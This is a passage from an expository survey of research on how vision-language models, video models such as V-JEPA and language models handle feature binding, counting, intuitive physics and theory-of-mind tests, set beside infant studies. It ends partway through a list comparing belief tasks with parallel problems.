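Vision-language models are language models that also accept pictures. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave four of them, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, tests that psychologists use to study binding in people. In one test, the model had to say whether a picture contained a green circle among red ones. All four models were always right, however many circles there were. In a harder version, the models looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to identify it. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number rose towards 50.

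The models made a similar mistake when describing scenes. Shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, a model might report a yellow X. The models made more errors when a scene had more trios like this. People make these mistakes too when they have to answer quickly, but they can avoid them by looking at one object at a time.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, tried to teach models the same habit. They trained two versions of an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, on pictures of up to ten objects. One learned to state the number of objects directly, and the other learned to give each object's coordinates, colour and shape first. On pictures of 11 to 15 objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to zero for the larger numbers, while the version that listed the objects first still did well. This is good evidence that going through objects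 one by one reduces binding errors. However, the training used thousands of answers with the coordinates filled in, so the model didn't discover the method itself.

The best models of 2026 mostly pass the search test. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right half the time, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were both right 98% of the time. GPT-5.5 wrote more reasoning as the number of letters grew, much as people take longer to search, but Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered almost immediately. In a different test, where models had to confirm that a set of vertical bars contained no tilted one, Claude was right on only 51 of 100 pictures, while GPT-5.5 made no mistakes.

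Smaller models do worse. *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) tested three lightweight Google models from 2025, which were wrong 40–50% of the time on some of the hardest searches. The types of search they got wrong most often were mostly the same ones that 1,250 people got wrong most often.

Models still differ widely in how well they count. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, measured the largest number of dots that each of nine models could count exactly at least 80% of the time. It was 3 for Grok 4.20, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Photographs were harder than dots, and on photographs of 8 to 80 objects the best model gave the exact number only 52% of the time. Letting the models put numbered marks on the objects rarely helped, because many models put the marks in the wrong places.

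A model can separate the objects in a picture correctly and still miscount them. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked models to list every shape in a crowded picture, with its type and location, and to state how many there were of each type. In one picture, GPT-6.1 correctly listed all 173 shapes, but the numbers it stated added up to 188. It produced a perfect list for 20 of 50 pictures and stated wrong numbers for 19 of those 20. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced perfect lists for 39 pictures and stated wrong numbers for all 39. A short program that counts the items on each list would have fixed these errors. For the other 30 pictures, GPT-6.1's lists contained mistakes.

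Even strong models fail at some visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 scored highest of six leading models, at 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. The people counted the loops correctly in all five tangles, and no model got any of them right. Counting the loops requires following each line through many crossings and linking parts that are far apart, which is where Singal found the same-object signal in vision transformers to be weakest. The puzzle results can't establish whether that weakness causes the errors, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

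## Intuitive physics learned from video

A person who watches a ball roll behind a sofa expects it to keep existing and to come out at the other end. Babies form similar expectations, and researchers have tested whether a machine can learn them from video alone. They borrowed a method that psychologists developed to test babies, who can't answer questions.

### What infants expect of objects

The violation-of-expectation method compares how long a baby looks at two similar events, one possible and one impossible. If the baby looks longer at the impossible one, it was probably surprised. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung through half a circle, like a drawbridge. Once the babies lost interest, the researchers put a box behind the screen. Sometimes the screen rose, hid the box and stopped on reaching it.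 Other times it swung all the way over, as if the box were not there. The babies looked longer at the full swing, even though that movement was already familiar. They apparently expected the box to stay and block the screen.

Looking time is an indirect measure, because a baby may find a bigger movement more interesting. Repeating the same movement beforehand until the baby gets bored reduces this problem but may not remove it.

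Experiments of this kind have produced evidence that infants have several expectations:

- Permanence: an object goes on existing when something hides it.
- Continuity: an object moves along a connected path and doesn't jump from place to place.
- Solidity: objects don't pass through each other.
- Constancy: an object doesn't suddenly change its shape or colour.
- Support: an object falls if nothing holds it up.
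- Inertia: a lifeless object doesn't change direction by itself.

### Core knowledge, learned rules and mental simulation

Spelke attributes these expectations to core knowledge, a small set of systems for thinking about objects, numbers, space and agents that evolution has built into people and other animals. Experiments support this view by showing that newly hatched chicks with almost no visual experience can work out which of two screens is big enough to hide an object.

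Baillargeon gives learning a larger role. In her account, babies start with a rough idea of each kind of event and add rules to it. At about three months, they expect a box to stay up if it touches a platform anywhere, even on the side. By about five months they expect it to need support from below, and by six and a half months they also consider how much of the box rests on the platform. But she also thinks that babies are born with a principle that objects persist.

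Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2013 that people have a mental simulator, similar to the software that moves objects in a video game. They showed people towers of blocks and asked whether the towers would fall. Their model simulated each tower several times, starting with the blocks in slightly different positions to reflect uncertainty about where they were. If the tower fell in seven runs out of ten, the model's estimate of the chance of falling was 70%. Its estimates were close to people's judgments, and it made some of the same mistakes, such as predicting that a stable but precarious-looking tower would fall. This theory is about how people use physical knowledge, so it is compatible with either account of where that knowledge comes from.

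PLATO, a model that Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, learned its physics from as little as 28 hours of video rather than from rules written by hand. Its prediction errors rose when objects vanished or passed through each other. But PLATO received masks that marked which pixels belonged to each object, and versions that didn't represent objects separately did much worse. The results therefore show that a machine can learn how objects behave when the objects have already been identified for it.

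### How V-JEPA learns

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested a network that had no masks, labels or slots for objects. V-JEPA, from Meta, learns by predicting hidden parts of ordinary videos, such as cooking tutorials:

1. The program takes 16 frames, about three seconds of video, and cuts them into patches. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels and lasts two frames, so a clip of 224 by 224 pixels has 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 patches.
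2. It hides large blocks of the picture for the whole length of the clip.
3. An encoder, which is a vision transformer, turns the visible patches into lists of numbers. These lists are the network's representation of the video.
4. A second network, the predictor, estimates the lists for the hidden patches.
5. A copy of the encoder processes the full clip and produces the actual lists.
6. Training changes the encoder and the predictor to bring the estimates closer to the actual lists.

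The system could make its predictions perfect by giving every patch the same list, but the representation would then be useless. To help prevent this, the copy in step 5 changes slowly. Its parameters are a running average of the encoder's, and each training step moves them at most 0.2% of the way towards the encoder's current values.

V-JEPA predicts lists of numbers from an encoder rather than pixels, and the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. In a video of a ball rolling under a tree, a network that predicts pixels has to guess the position of every leaf, whereas V-JEPA's encoder can omit the leaves and still represent the ball.

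### How surprise is computed

After training, Garrido and colleagues froze the network and gave it the opening frames of a test clip. The predictor estimated the representation of the next frames, and the encoder then processed the real ones. They defined surprise as the size of the error:

surprise = sum of |predicted − actual| over all the numbers in the lists

If the predicted list is (0.2, 0.7) and the actual list is (0.5, 0.6), the surprise is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The program moves forward two frames at a time, repeats the calculation and averages the results over the clip.

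The test clips come in pairs that match except for one event. For example, a ball may roll behind a screen in both clips, but in one it is gone when the screen drops. V-JEPA gets a pair right if its average surprise is higher for the impossible clip, so guessing would score 50%. The clips have to match because the differences in surprise are tiny. For object permanence, the average surprise was about 0.56, and the impossible event raised it by only about 0.008. An extra moving object could easily have a larger effect.

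### Results on IntPhys

IntPhys is a set of computer-generated clips that test object permanence, continuity and shape constancy. V-JEPA was right on 98% of its 180 pairs of clips. It scored 66% on GRASP, a similar set that covers more kinds of events, and 62% on InfLevel, a set of filmed scenes.

VideoMAEv2, a network that predicts pixels, did only slightly better than networks with random parameters. So did two multimodal language models of the time, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Garrido and colleagues could not measure surprise in the language models, so they showed each model both clips and asked which one was impossible. Gemini declined to choose in 10–15% of cases, which the researchers counted as errors.

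V-JEPA had trouble with events in which objects affect each other, and did no better than untrained networks on solidity and collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions are rare in the training videos, or that a system may have to handle objects to learn how they interact. R-NEM, with its built-in groups, had learned about collisions from much simpler videos.

V-JEPA needed little variety in its training videos. A version trained on 128 hours of tutorials still scored above 70% on each of the three IntPhys properties. Garrido and colleagues conclude that intuitive physics does not require built-in core knowledge. Their result is evidence that a general learning method can reach these scores without it, but weaker evidence that babies learn in the same way, because even the 128-hour version repeated its videos until it had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video.

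### Checks on the 98%

On a larger, private set of IntPhys clips, the largest V-JEPA was wrong 0.19% of the time on pairs where an object broke continuity behind a screen, while people were wrong 40% of the time. A better grasp of physics seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. When Garrido and colleagues scored clips one at a time, without the matching clip for comparison, the network was only moderately better than people.

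In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) pointed out that a teleporting object breaks the laws of physics but also moves in a way that real video almost never shows. V-JEPA's surprise might therefore reflect unusual motion. To separate the two explanations, they transformed clips in ways that keep the low-level statistics of the motion. A left-right flip leaves the physics intact, since a falling cup still falls in the mirror image. An up-down flip makes the cup fall upwards, and playing the clip backwards can make it jump back onto the table.

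On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for upside-down and reversed clips but not for mirrored ones, as it should if the network has learned about gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, surprise rose only for the mirrored clips, which no account of physics explains. This result doesn't show what V-JEPA was responding to, but it considerably weakens the 98% score as evidence of intuitive physics, because that score came from IntPhys.

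In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, a second Meta team, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026), report a more specific flaw. The original clips contained a "rendering shortcut", a clue left by the software that drew them. When the team rebuilt the test without it, the best models they tried scored about 71%. These included V-JEPA's successor, V-JEPA 2, which had scored 87% on the original clips. The new score is still well above chance, so some sensitivity to impossible events remains, but it is a much more modest result than 98%.

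Averaging surprise over the whole picture can also hide where it comes from. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the place and time of each violation in the clips DeepMind made for PLATO, and counted only the surprise there. For a small V-JEPA trained on video from children's head cameras, accuracy on continuity fell from about 80% to 54%, because most of its apparent success had come from other parts of the picture. For a much larger V-JEPA trained on ordinary video, accuracy rose from about 68% to 73%, so its surprise was in roughly the right place. On inertia, all four models tested scored below 50% by either measure.

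### IntPhys 2

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, made a harder test with realistic scenery, shadows, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of sight. Each scene has four clips. In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path:

| | Ball changes course | Ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the way | possible | impossible |
| No brick | impossible | possible |

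A system can identify the impossible clips only by considering the brick and the ball's path together, so this is a test of relations as well as physics.

| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos (Nvidia) | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not in this comparison | 96.4% |

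Guessing would score 50%, and the models' figures are their best results from several settings, so every system was at or near chance. But the clips last about ten seconds, and V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time. If an object stays hidden for longer than that, the network loses the information it needs, so some of these failures may be due to limited memory.

### What trained readouts recover

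A network may contain information about physics that doesn't show up in its prediction errors. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) looked for this information by freezing several video models and training small readouts, called probes, to label clips as possible or impossible.

The best readout on Minimal Video Pairs, a collection of closely matched clips, used V-JEPA and got both clips right in 95.0% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best result on IntPhys 2 was 73.9%, using VideoMAE, which predicts pixels.

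In the IntPhys 2 figure, a scene counts as correct only if both possible clips get higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Random scores would rank the four clips in any of 24 equally likely orders. Four of those orders are correct, because the two possible clips can take the top two places in either order and the two impossible clips can take the bottom two in either order. The chance level is therefore one in six, or about 17%.

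By that standard 73.9% is a strong result, but it isn't comparable with the 57.5% that V-JEPA 2 scored on a test where guessing gives 50%. It is also imprecise, because the test had only 51 scenes, each worth about two percentage points. The readouts were also trained on 604 clips with the right answers, while V-JEPA's surprise measure had no such training. The 95.0% needs similar caution because nearly all of those pairs came from InfLevel and GRASP, which repeat a few experimental set-ups many times, so a readout could learn what a violation looks like in each set-up. IntPhys 2 has more varied scenes.

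In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) used readouts to examine how V-JEPA 2 represents physics. In the early layers, readouts classified IntPhys clips as possible or impossible with only around 50% accuracy. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy rose sharply to 85–95%. These readouts were trained on the original IntPhys, so the rendering clue may have raised their accuracy too. But a ball's direction of motion became readable at the same depth, which the researchers measured on their own separate videos.

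A mental simulator like Battaglia's would use one record of an object's speed and direction for every physical judgement. Joseph and colleagues found no such shared record in V-JEPA 2. The patterns of activity that carried direction hardly overlapped with those that separated possible from impossible clips, and direction was spread over dozens of dimensions. When they disrupted part of the network's processing at that depth, it did much worse on physics, but its ability to classify photographs barely changed. V-JEPA 2 therefore uses that processing to make physical judgements, but it doesn't seem to have a reusable physics engine. This may help explain why success on one test carries over so poorly to another.

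### A child's view and learning by doing

Infants don't learn from instructional videos, so researchers have also trained V-JEPA on video of what children see. *SAYCam* is a collection of about 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. *Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data* describes a V-JEPA trained on SAYCam that did about as well on IntPhys 2 as leading models trained on 10,000 times as much data. Those leading models scored close to chance, so matching them is only weak evidence that training on a child's view helps. The paper concludes that neither a larger set of videos nor one closer to what children see is enough for current designs to learn intuitive physics.

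Xu and Cai trained another V-JEPA on a larger collection, BabyView. The model processed about 1,500 hours of video in total, roughly what a five-month-old has seen at ten waking hours a day. It scored near 50% on the PLATO clips and in the mid-50s on IntPhys. A five-month-old would presumably do better, but a baby also has touch, sound and depth, and moves its own head. The result also doesn't show that video from a child's viewpoint is worse for training than tutorials, because this V-JEPA was small and trained on about 2.7 million clips, counting repeats, while the standard version trained on 277 million.

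Many psychologists think that children learn physics by handling things. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, tested this idea on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, using pictures of block towers. One version learned by trial and error, stating how far to move a block and receiving a reward that depended on the result. Another learned from examples of the best answer.

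Both versions did well on the tasks they were trained for. At judging whether a tower was stable, the version trained by trial and error reached 94.3% and the version trained on examples reached 96.9%. But neither reliably transferred what it had learned. After training to slide a misplaced top block to the centre of its tower, both scored the full 20 points. When the misplaced block was on the floor and had to move further, both scored slightly below zero. On photographs of real wooden towers, the versions trained to judge stability were right about 60% of the time, which was worse than people.

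The experiment is a limited test of learning by doing, because each trial was a single action and the model never saw what happened to the tower. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also tried a task in which the model saw the results of two earlier moves before choosing the third. The model learned this task but couldn't then do the single-picture version. A baby who knocks over a tower gets much richer feedback than either task provides, so learning by doing might still work with longer and more varied play.

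### Planning with V-JEPA 2

A network can be useful even if its grasp of physics is imperfect. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then added a predictor that takes a robot's actions into account. Villar-Corrales and colleagues note that this second stage used less than 62 hours of robot video. The system could then pick up and move objects with robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data.

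Such a system plans as follows:

1. It receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new position, and encodes it.
2. It considers many possible sequences of actions and predicts the representation that each would lead to.
3. It picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal.
4. The robot carries out the first part of that sequence, and the system plans again from what the camera now shows.

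Anyone can change this model's goal by supplying a different picture, so it is the kind of model that Lake and colleagues found the DQN lacked. Yann LeCun, one of V-JEPA's designers, also makes this kind of model central to his argument against relying on larger language models.

Planning still works best over short distances. Villar-Corrales and colleagues built a similar system that also uses sound and tested it on navigation in simulated houses. It reached 92% of goals that were two seconds away, but only 1.7% of goals in other rooms, 5 to 10 metres away. When the researchers gave the planner a perfect measure of how close each option was to the goal, it reached 46.5% of those goals in other rooms. The predictions and the distance estimates based on them were therefore a bigger obstacle than the search for a good plan.

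### Physical errors in generated video

Video generators can produce scenes that look real but get the physics wrong. In *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Nvidia's Cosmos models and other generators the start of a video and compared the continuation with what really happens. In one test, they tracked a falling ball and calculated its acceleration. The ball often followed a convincing path but did not accelerate at the 9.8 metres per second squared that gravity produces.

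Errors also built up over time. In one Cosmos model's continuations of simulated scenes, objects overlapped their correct positions by an average of 45% over 33 frames and 26% over 121 frames. Some drift is unavoidable because a tiny error in a bounce changes all the motion that follows, but a robot trained on such videos would learn the wrong physics.

Newer commercial generators also make many mistakes. In *PhyRubric* (2026), a test of everyday physics in videos made from written descriptions, Seedance 2.5 scored 44.2% and Veo 3.1 scored 36.2%. The best open model scored 14.9%. Some generators avoided errors by not showing the event, such as a glass falling. Open models did this in 20% to 44.5% of cases, compared with less than 9% for Seedance and Veo.

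Generators may nevertheless contain more physical information than their videos show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) describes readouts trained on the internal activity of three generators. On IntPhys 2, these readouts classified single clips about as well as readouts trained on V-JEPA 2 and similar networks, with accuracies of roughly 55% to 68% across all models. These accuracies are low, but they show that a bad video does not prove that the generator lacks information about the physics involved.

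### Multimodal models in late 2026

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models newer than those Garrido and colleagues used. It gave them 522 questions about pictures and videos that people can answer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. On physical and spatial questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% and people scored 94.9%. Progress has been fast, since GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 26.3%. The models answered in their own words, which leaves little room for lucky guesses. Without the pictures, Astra's score on the physical questions fell to 5.5%.

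Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of the failures across all models and topics to misperceiving something visible, such as the size of a gap, and 41% to missing something the picture only implied. Only about 5% came from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right facts. More thinking time therefore helps less than it does in mathematics, because the model is often reasoning about a scene it has misread.

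Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon on a task that requires tracking hidden objects. The model first learns from a video which sound goes with which movement of three cups. It is then given a series of sounds and must work out where the ball under one of the cups ended up. People were right 84.4% of the time, while Gemini 4 Argon was right 50.8%, about the same as guessing between the two options. It did better on an easier task with characters moving on a grid, where it was enough to count the sounds regardless of their order. It scored 60.9% on that task, and 75.7% when the researchers hinted that it could count.

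## Intuitive psychology: infant tests and false-belief tests

An observer needs to know a rolling ball's position, its speed and what is in its way to predict where it will go. Predicting where a person will go also requires knowing what the person wants and believes.

Goals and beliefs are both relations. A goal links an agent to an object, as when a girl wants a ball. A belief links an agent to a state of affairs that may not be real, as when the girl believes the ball is in the cupboard but it is in the garden. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) draws a person's view of a situation as a graph that connects agents, pieces of information and belief-like states. Goals and beliefs aren't visible in video frames, so a system that learns without labels has to infer them from what agents do. Because infants show part of this ability in their first year, Lake and colleagues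 included it in their list of what the DQN lacked.

### Woodward's reaching experiment

The psychologist Amanda Woodward published the best-known infant experiment on goals in 1998. It works like this:

1. A baby watches a hand reach out and grasp one of two toys, for instance a ball on the left and not a bear on the right.
2. The researcher repeats the reach until the baby gets bored.
3. The researcher swaps the toys, so the ball is now on the right.
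4. The hand reaches either to the right for the ball (a new movement towards the old toy) or to the left for the bear (the old movement towards a new toy).

Babies looked longer at the reach for the bear, even though they had seen that movement many times. They had apparently understood the first reaches as aimed at the ball, not as movements to the left. Woodward found this in nine-month-olds, and *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* cites later variations in which five-month-olds did the same.

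György Gergely and colleagues found in 1995 that babies also expect agents to be efficient. One-year-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a big circle. When the researchers removed the obstacle, the babies were more surprised if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns experiments like these into cartoons that can be shown to both babies and machines. Simple shapes, one of which is the agent, move around a grid seen from above. In each episode, the agent behaves consistently in eight short videos, then does something expected or unexpected in a test video. In the version of Woodward's experiment, there are two objects, and the agent goes to the same one eight times before they swap places.

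The researchers tested three neural networks. Two predicted the agent's next movement and the third predicted the next frame of the video. A network got a pair of test videos right if its largest prediction error was higher for the unexpected one, so guessing would score 50%.

Before the test, the networks trained on most of a set of 28,000 episodes that contained only ordinary behaviour. In some episodes the agent crossed the grid to reach a single object, and in others it chose between two objects right next to it. The test combined these by having the agent choose between objects at a distance. It therefore tested the claim that a general system can handle new combinations of familiar things.

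The networks learned the training tasks but mostly failed to combine them. Two scored at chance on the version of Woodward's experiment because they tended to predict that the agent would go to whichever object was nearer. The third scored 26.3%. It had learned to predict that the agent would return to the same place, whereas Woodward's babies expected the agent to go for the same object.

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues then showed the cartoons to 11-month-olds over Zoom (*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, 2023). Their main experiment included 58 babies, 47 to 49 of whom were tested on each task.

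| Unexpected event | Networks' accuracy | Were the babies more surprised by it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to the other object after a swap | 26–48% | Yes |
| Agent takes a familiar detour although the obstacle has gone | 93–99% | Yes |
| Agent, and not a newcomer, goes to the other object | 48–50% | No clear difference |
| Agent goes to the other object although it could reach its usual one | 74–82% | No clear difference |
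| Agent fetches a key it doesn't need | 67–80% | No clear difference |

A sixth task involved an agent that had always taken inefficient paths. When it took another one, the babies' surprise was not clear by itself, but it did not differ measurably from their surprise when an efficient agent took a detour.

The babies therefore showed clear expectations on only two of the six tasks. The result for swapped objects was only just statistically significant, though a smaller first experiment had found the same thing. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the moving obstacles may have confused the babies in some of the other tasks, and that the babies had never handled a key like the one in the cartoon. The answers counted as correct on those tasks come from earlier studies with real hands and toys, not from how babies respond to these videos.

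None of the three networks behaved much like the babies. An imaginary observer that was never surprised would have matched the babies better, with an average error of 0.14 compared with 0.30 to 0.49 for the networks. That is a poor result for the networks, but it also reflects how mild the babies' reactions were. As with Frostbite, the networks started with nothing and were compared with learners who had already spent months watching people.

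### Later models of goals

A program can do much better if its designers supply the psychology. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, wrote one that assumes agents have preferences, choose goals and plan routes. It works backwards from an agent's movements to the goal that best explains them, using this rule for how likely an agent is to take action *a* in situation *s*:

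P(*a*) = e^(*β* × *Q*(*s*, *a*)) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all possible actions

Here *Q* is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action, and *β* (beta) measures how efficient the agent is. If *β* is zero, the agent moves at random.

Suppose a ball is three steps to the agent's left, a bear is three steps to its right, and *β* is 1. An agent that wants the ball needs three steps if it goes left first and five if it goes right first. It will go left with probability e^−3 ÷ (e^−3 + e^−5) = 0.88. An agent that wants the bear will go left with probability 0.12. If the program starts with even odds, its estimate of the probability that the agent wants the ball rises to 88% after one step to the left and to 98% after a second.

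Over the eight videos, the program gradually estimates what each agent prefers and how efficient it is. It treats a test video as surprising if it requires a big change in those estimates or is hard to explain at all. The program scored between 94.9% and 99.7% on every part of the benchmark. But it received the positions of the shapes instead of pixels, and its designers had built in the idea of a goal. Like a graph network that starts from a list of objects, it provides evidence of what knowledge is enough for the benchmark but doesn't show how a machine could acquire that knowledge.

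Learned networks have improved too. *Comparing Intuitions About Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions* (Hein and Diepold, 2022) found that a video transformer matched the babies more closely than the earlier networks had, although it relied on quirks of its training videos. *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) combined a graph network with a transformer and reported the best results so far on three of the benchmark's five groups of tasks, with gains of up to 48.9%. Zhi-Xuan's program had scored too high to be beaten by that much, so the comparison must have been with other learned networks. The combined network could link a preference to a particular agent, which the first three networks could not. A built-in structure for relations seems to have helped here, as it had with towers of blocks.

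### The Sally-Anne task

The agents in these cartoons can see the whole grid, so they never have false beliefs. Psychologists test children's understanding of beliefs with a story:

1. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room.
2. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box.
3. Sally comes back. Where will she look for it?

The right answer is the basket. Most children start to get this right at about four, and younger ones tend to say that Sally will look in the box. The test works only if Sally's belief is false, because if she had watched Anne move the marble, a child who ignored Sally and reported where the marble was would also be right.

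Researchers call the ability to reason about mental states "theory of mind", a term that David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced in 1978 when they asked whether chimpanzees have it. In harder versions of the task, the test-taker must work out what one character thinks another character believes.

### Language models in 2023 and 2024

Michal Kosinski gave stories of this kind to OpenAI's GPT models. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), he reported that the models solved standard false-belief tasks about as often as young children and argued that the ability had emerged from training on language.

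Tomer Ullman, who had taken on Frostbite himself in 2016, replied in 2023 with slightly altered stories that GPT-3 got wrong. His stories have been public ever since, and later models may have trained on them. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote new ones on the same principles. One goes roughly like this:

- Ordinary version: a shoe box contains children's toys. Nobody can see inside, and the label reads "nike shoes". Jake, who has never seen the box before, reads the label. What does he believe is in it?
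- Altered version: the same, but the box is made of see-through cardboard.

In the ordinary version Jake believes the box contains shoes, and in the altered one he can see the toys. The stories share nearly all their words, including the misleading label. A model that has learned to answer with the label whenever it differs from the contents will get the first right and the second wrong, while a model that works out what Jake can see will get both right. The alteration therefore controls for success from recognising the type of story. In other alterations with the same purpose, Jake cannot read, a friend has told him to ignore the label, or he packed the box himself.

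*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with large samples of people on a wider range of tasks. According to the summary in *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, both people and models made almost no mistakes on ordinary false-belief stories, and GPT-4 was better than people at recognising irony. Both GPT models struggled with faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it.

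LLaMA2-70B did at least as well as people on faux pas tests, but further analysis suggested that it was biased towards answering that the speaker didn't know something. In a faux pas the speaker never knows, so the bias produced right answers. The same could happen in any test where the right answer is always that the character doesn't know.

### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they do

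SimpleToM, a 2024 benchmark, separated two questions that the Sally-Anne task combines. In one story, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. The first question is whether she knows about the mould, and the second is whether she will pay for the can or report the mould. Models of the time usually got the first question right but often failed the second, even though its answer follows from the first.

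*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that learns to predict actions without labels for beliefs, which it treats as hidden variables that explain behaviour. On SimpleToM and two similar tests, it often predicted actions at least as well as rival methods, and its answers about beliefs were usually among the best. This approach is closer to unsupervised relational reasoning than most work on the subject, though the tests involve a single step and only a few possible beliefs.

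### Reasoning models

De Haan and colleagues tested models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek's R1. All of them passed the Sally-Anne task, and only the small Grok-3-mini erred on the version with a belief about a belief. They also got most of the altered stories right. When the box was transparent, all of them correctly answered that Jake would believe it contained toys, except Grok-3-mini, which earned half marks. In a story where Lin phones Adu to say that he is moving a flower, all of them correctly answered that Adu would look in the new place.

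Claude did worse with its reasoning switched off. In the story where Jake packs the box with toys and then labels it "nike shoes" himself, Claude answered that he would believe the label. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself. De Haan and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the models already had the ability and that reasoning made them use it more reliably. The results fit this interpretation, but switching off Claude's reasoning doesn't undo its reasoning training, so the comparison can't establish what the training added.

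Nearly every model still failed on two alterations. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Adu then comes back into the room. The intended answer is that he will look on the suitcase, because the flower is in plain sight. Every model answered "the chest", and Claude's reasoning described the story as "a classic false belief task". In the other, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium, and only GPT-5 got at least half marks.

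De Haan and colleagues think these two stories require a reader to picture the room. Claude's remark suggests a simpler explanation, that it recognised a familiar type of story and gave the usual answer. But the intended answer is debatable, because Adu might still expect to find the flower on the chest until he looks around. Nobody tested these new stories on people, and Strachan and colleagues had found that adults sometimes fail altered versions too. The test is also small, with one story for each alteration.

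A larger set of results points to a more definite weakness. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores from a benchmark that mixes stories in which a character misses the move with stories in which the character knows about it:

| Model | False beliefs | True beliefs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% | 73% |

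A program that assumed every character had missed the move would get all the false beliefs right and the true ones wrong. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, erred in that direction. Its perfect score on false beliefs overstates its ability, since its average was less than nine points above GPT-4o's. These models date from 2024, so the figures don't describe the systems of late 2026.

Computer-generated stories can be much harder than hand-written ones. Melanie Sclar and colleagues built a program that varies who enters or leaves, what moves and who tells whom, and searches for combinations that models get wrong. On the stories it found, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0%. Because the program selected difficult stories, these scores don't measure how often the models fail in general.

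### Tests that require action

In an interactive test, a model has to act on what others know rather than answer questions about beliefs. *EnactToM* (2026) has models control agents that must coordinate in a simulated environment. Several models scored substantially higher on direct questions about beliefs than on the tasks themselves. This is a broader form of the gap in SimpleToM, but a model can also fail such a task for other reasons, such as poor planning.

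Decrypto, another test from 2026, is a word game in which players must consider what their teammates and opponents know. The language models tested did worse than people and worse than simple programs that only compare how similar words are in meaning. This result is harder to blame on the task's complexity, because the simple programs cannot represent other players at all. Answering written questions about Sally is mostly a solved problem, but the models tested in the first half of 2026 were still weak at using the same information in a shared task.

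### Beliefs, photographs and Python

A right answer doesn't reveal how a model produced it, so some researchers have examined the networks themselves. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared three kinds of problem that have the same structure:

- Belief: Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
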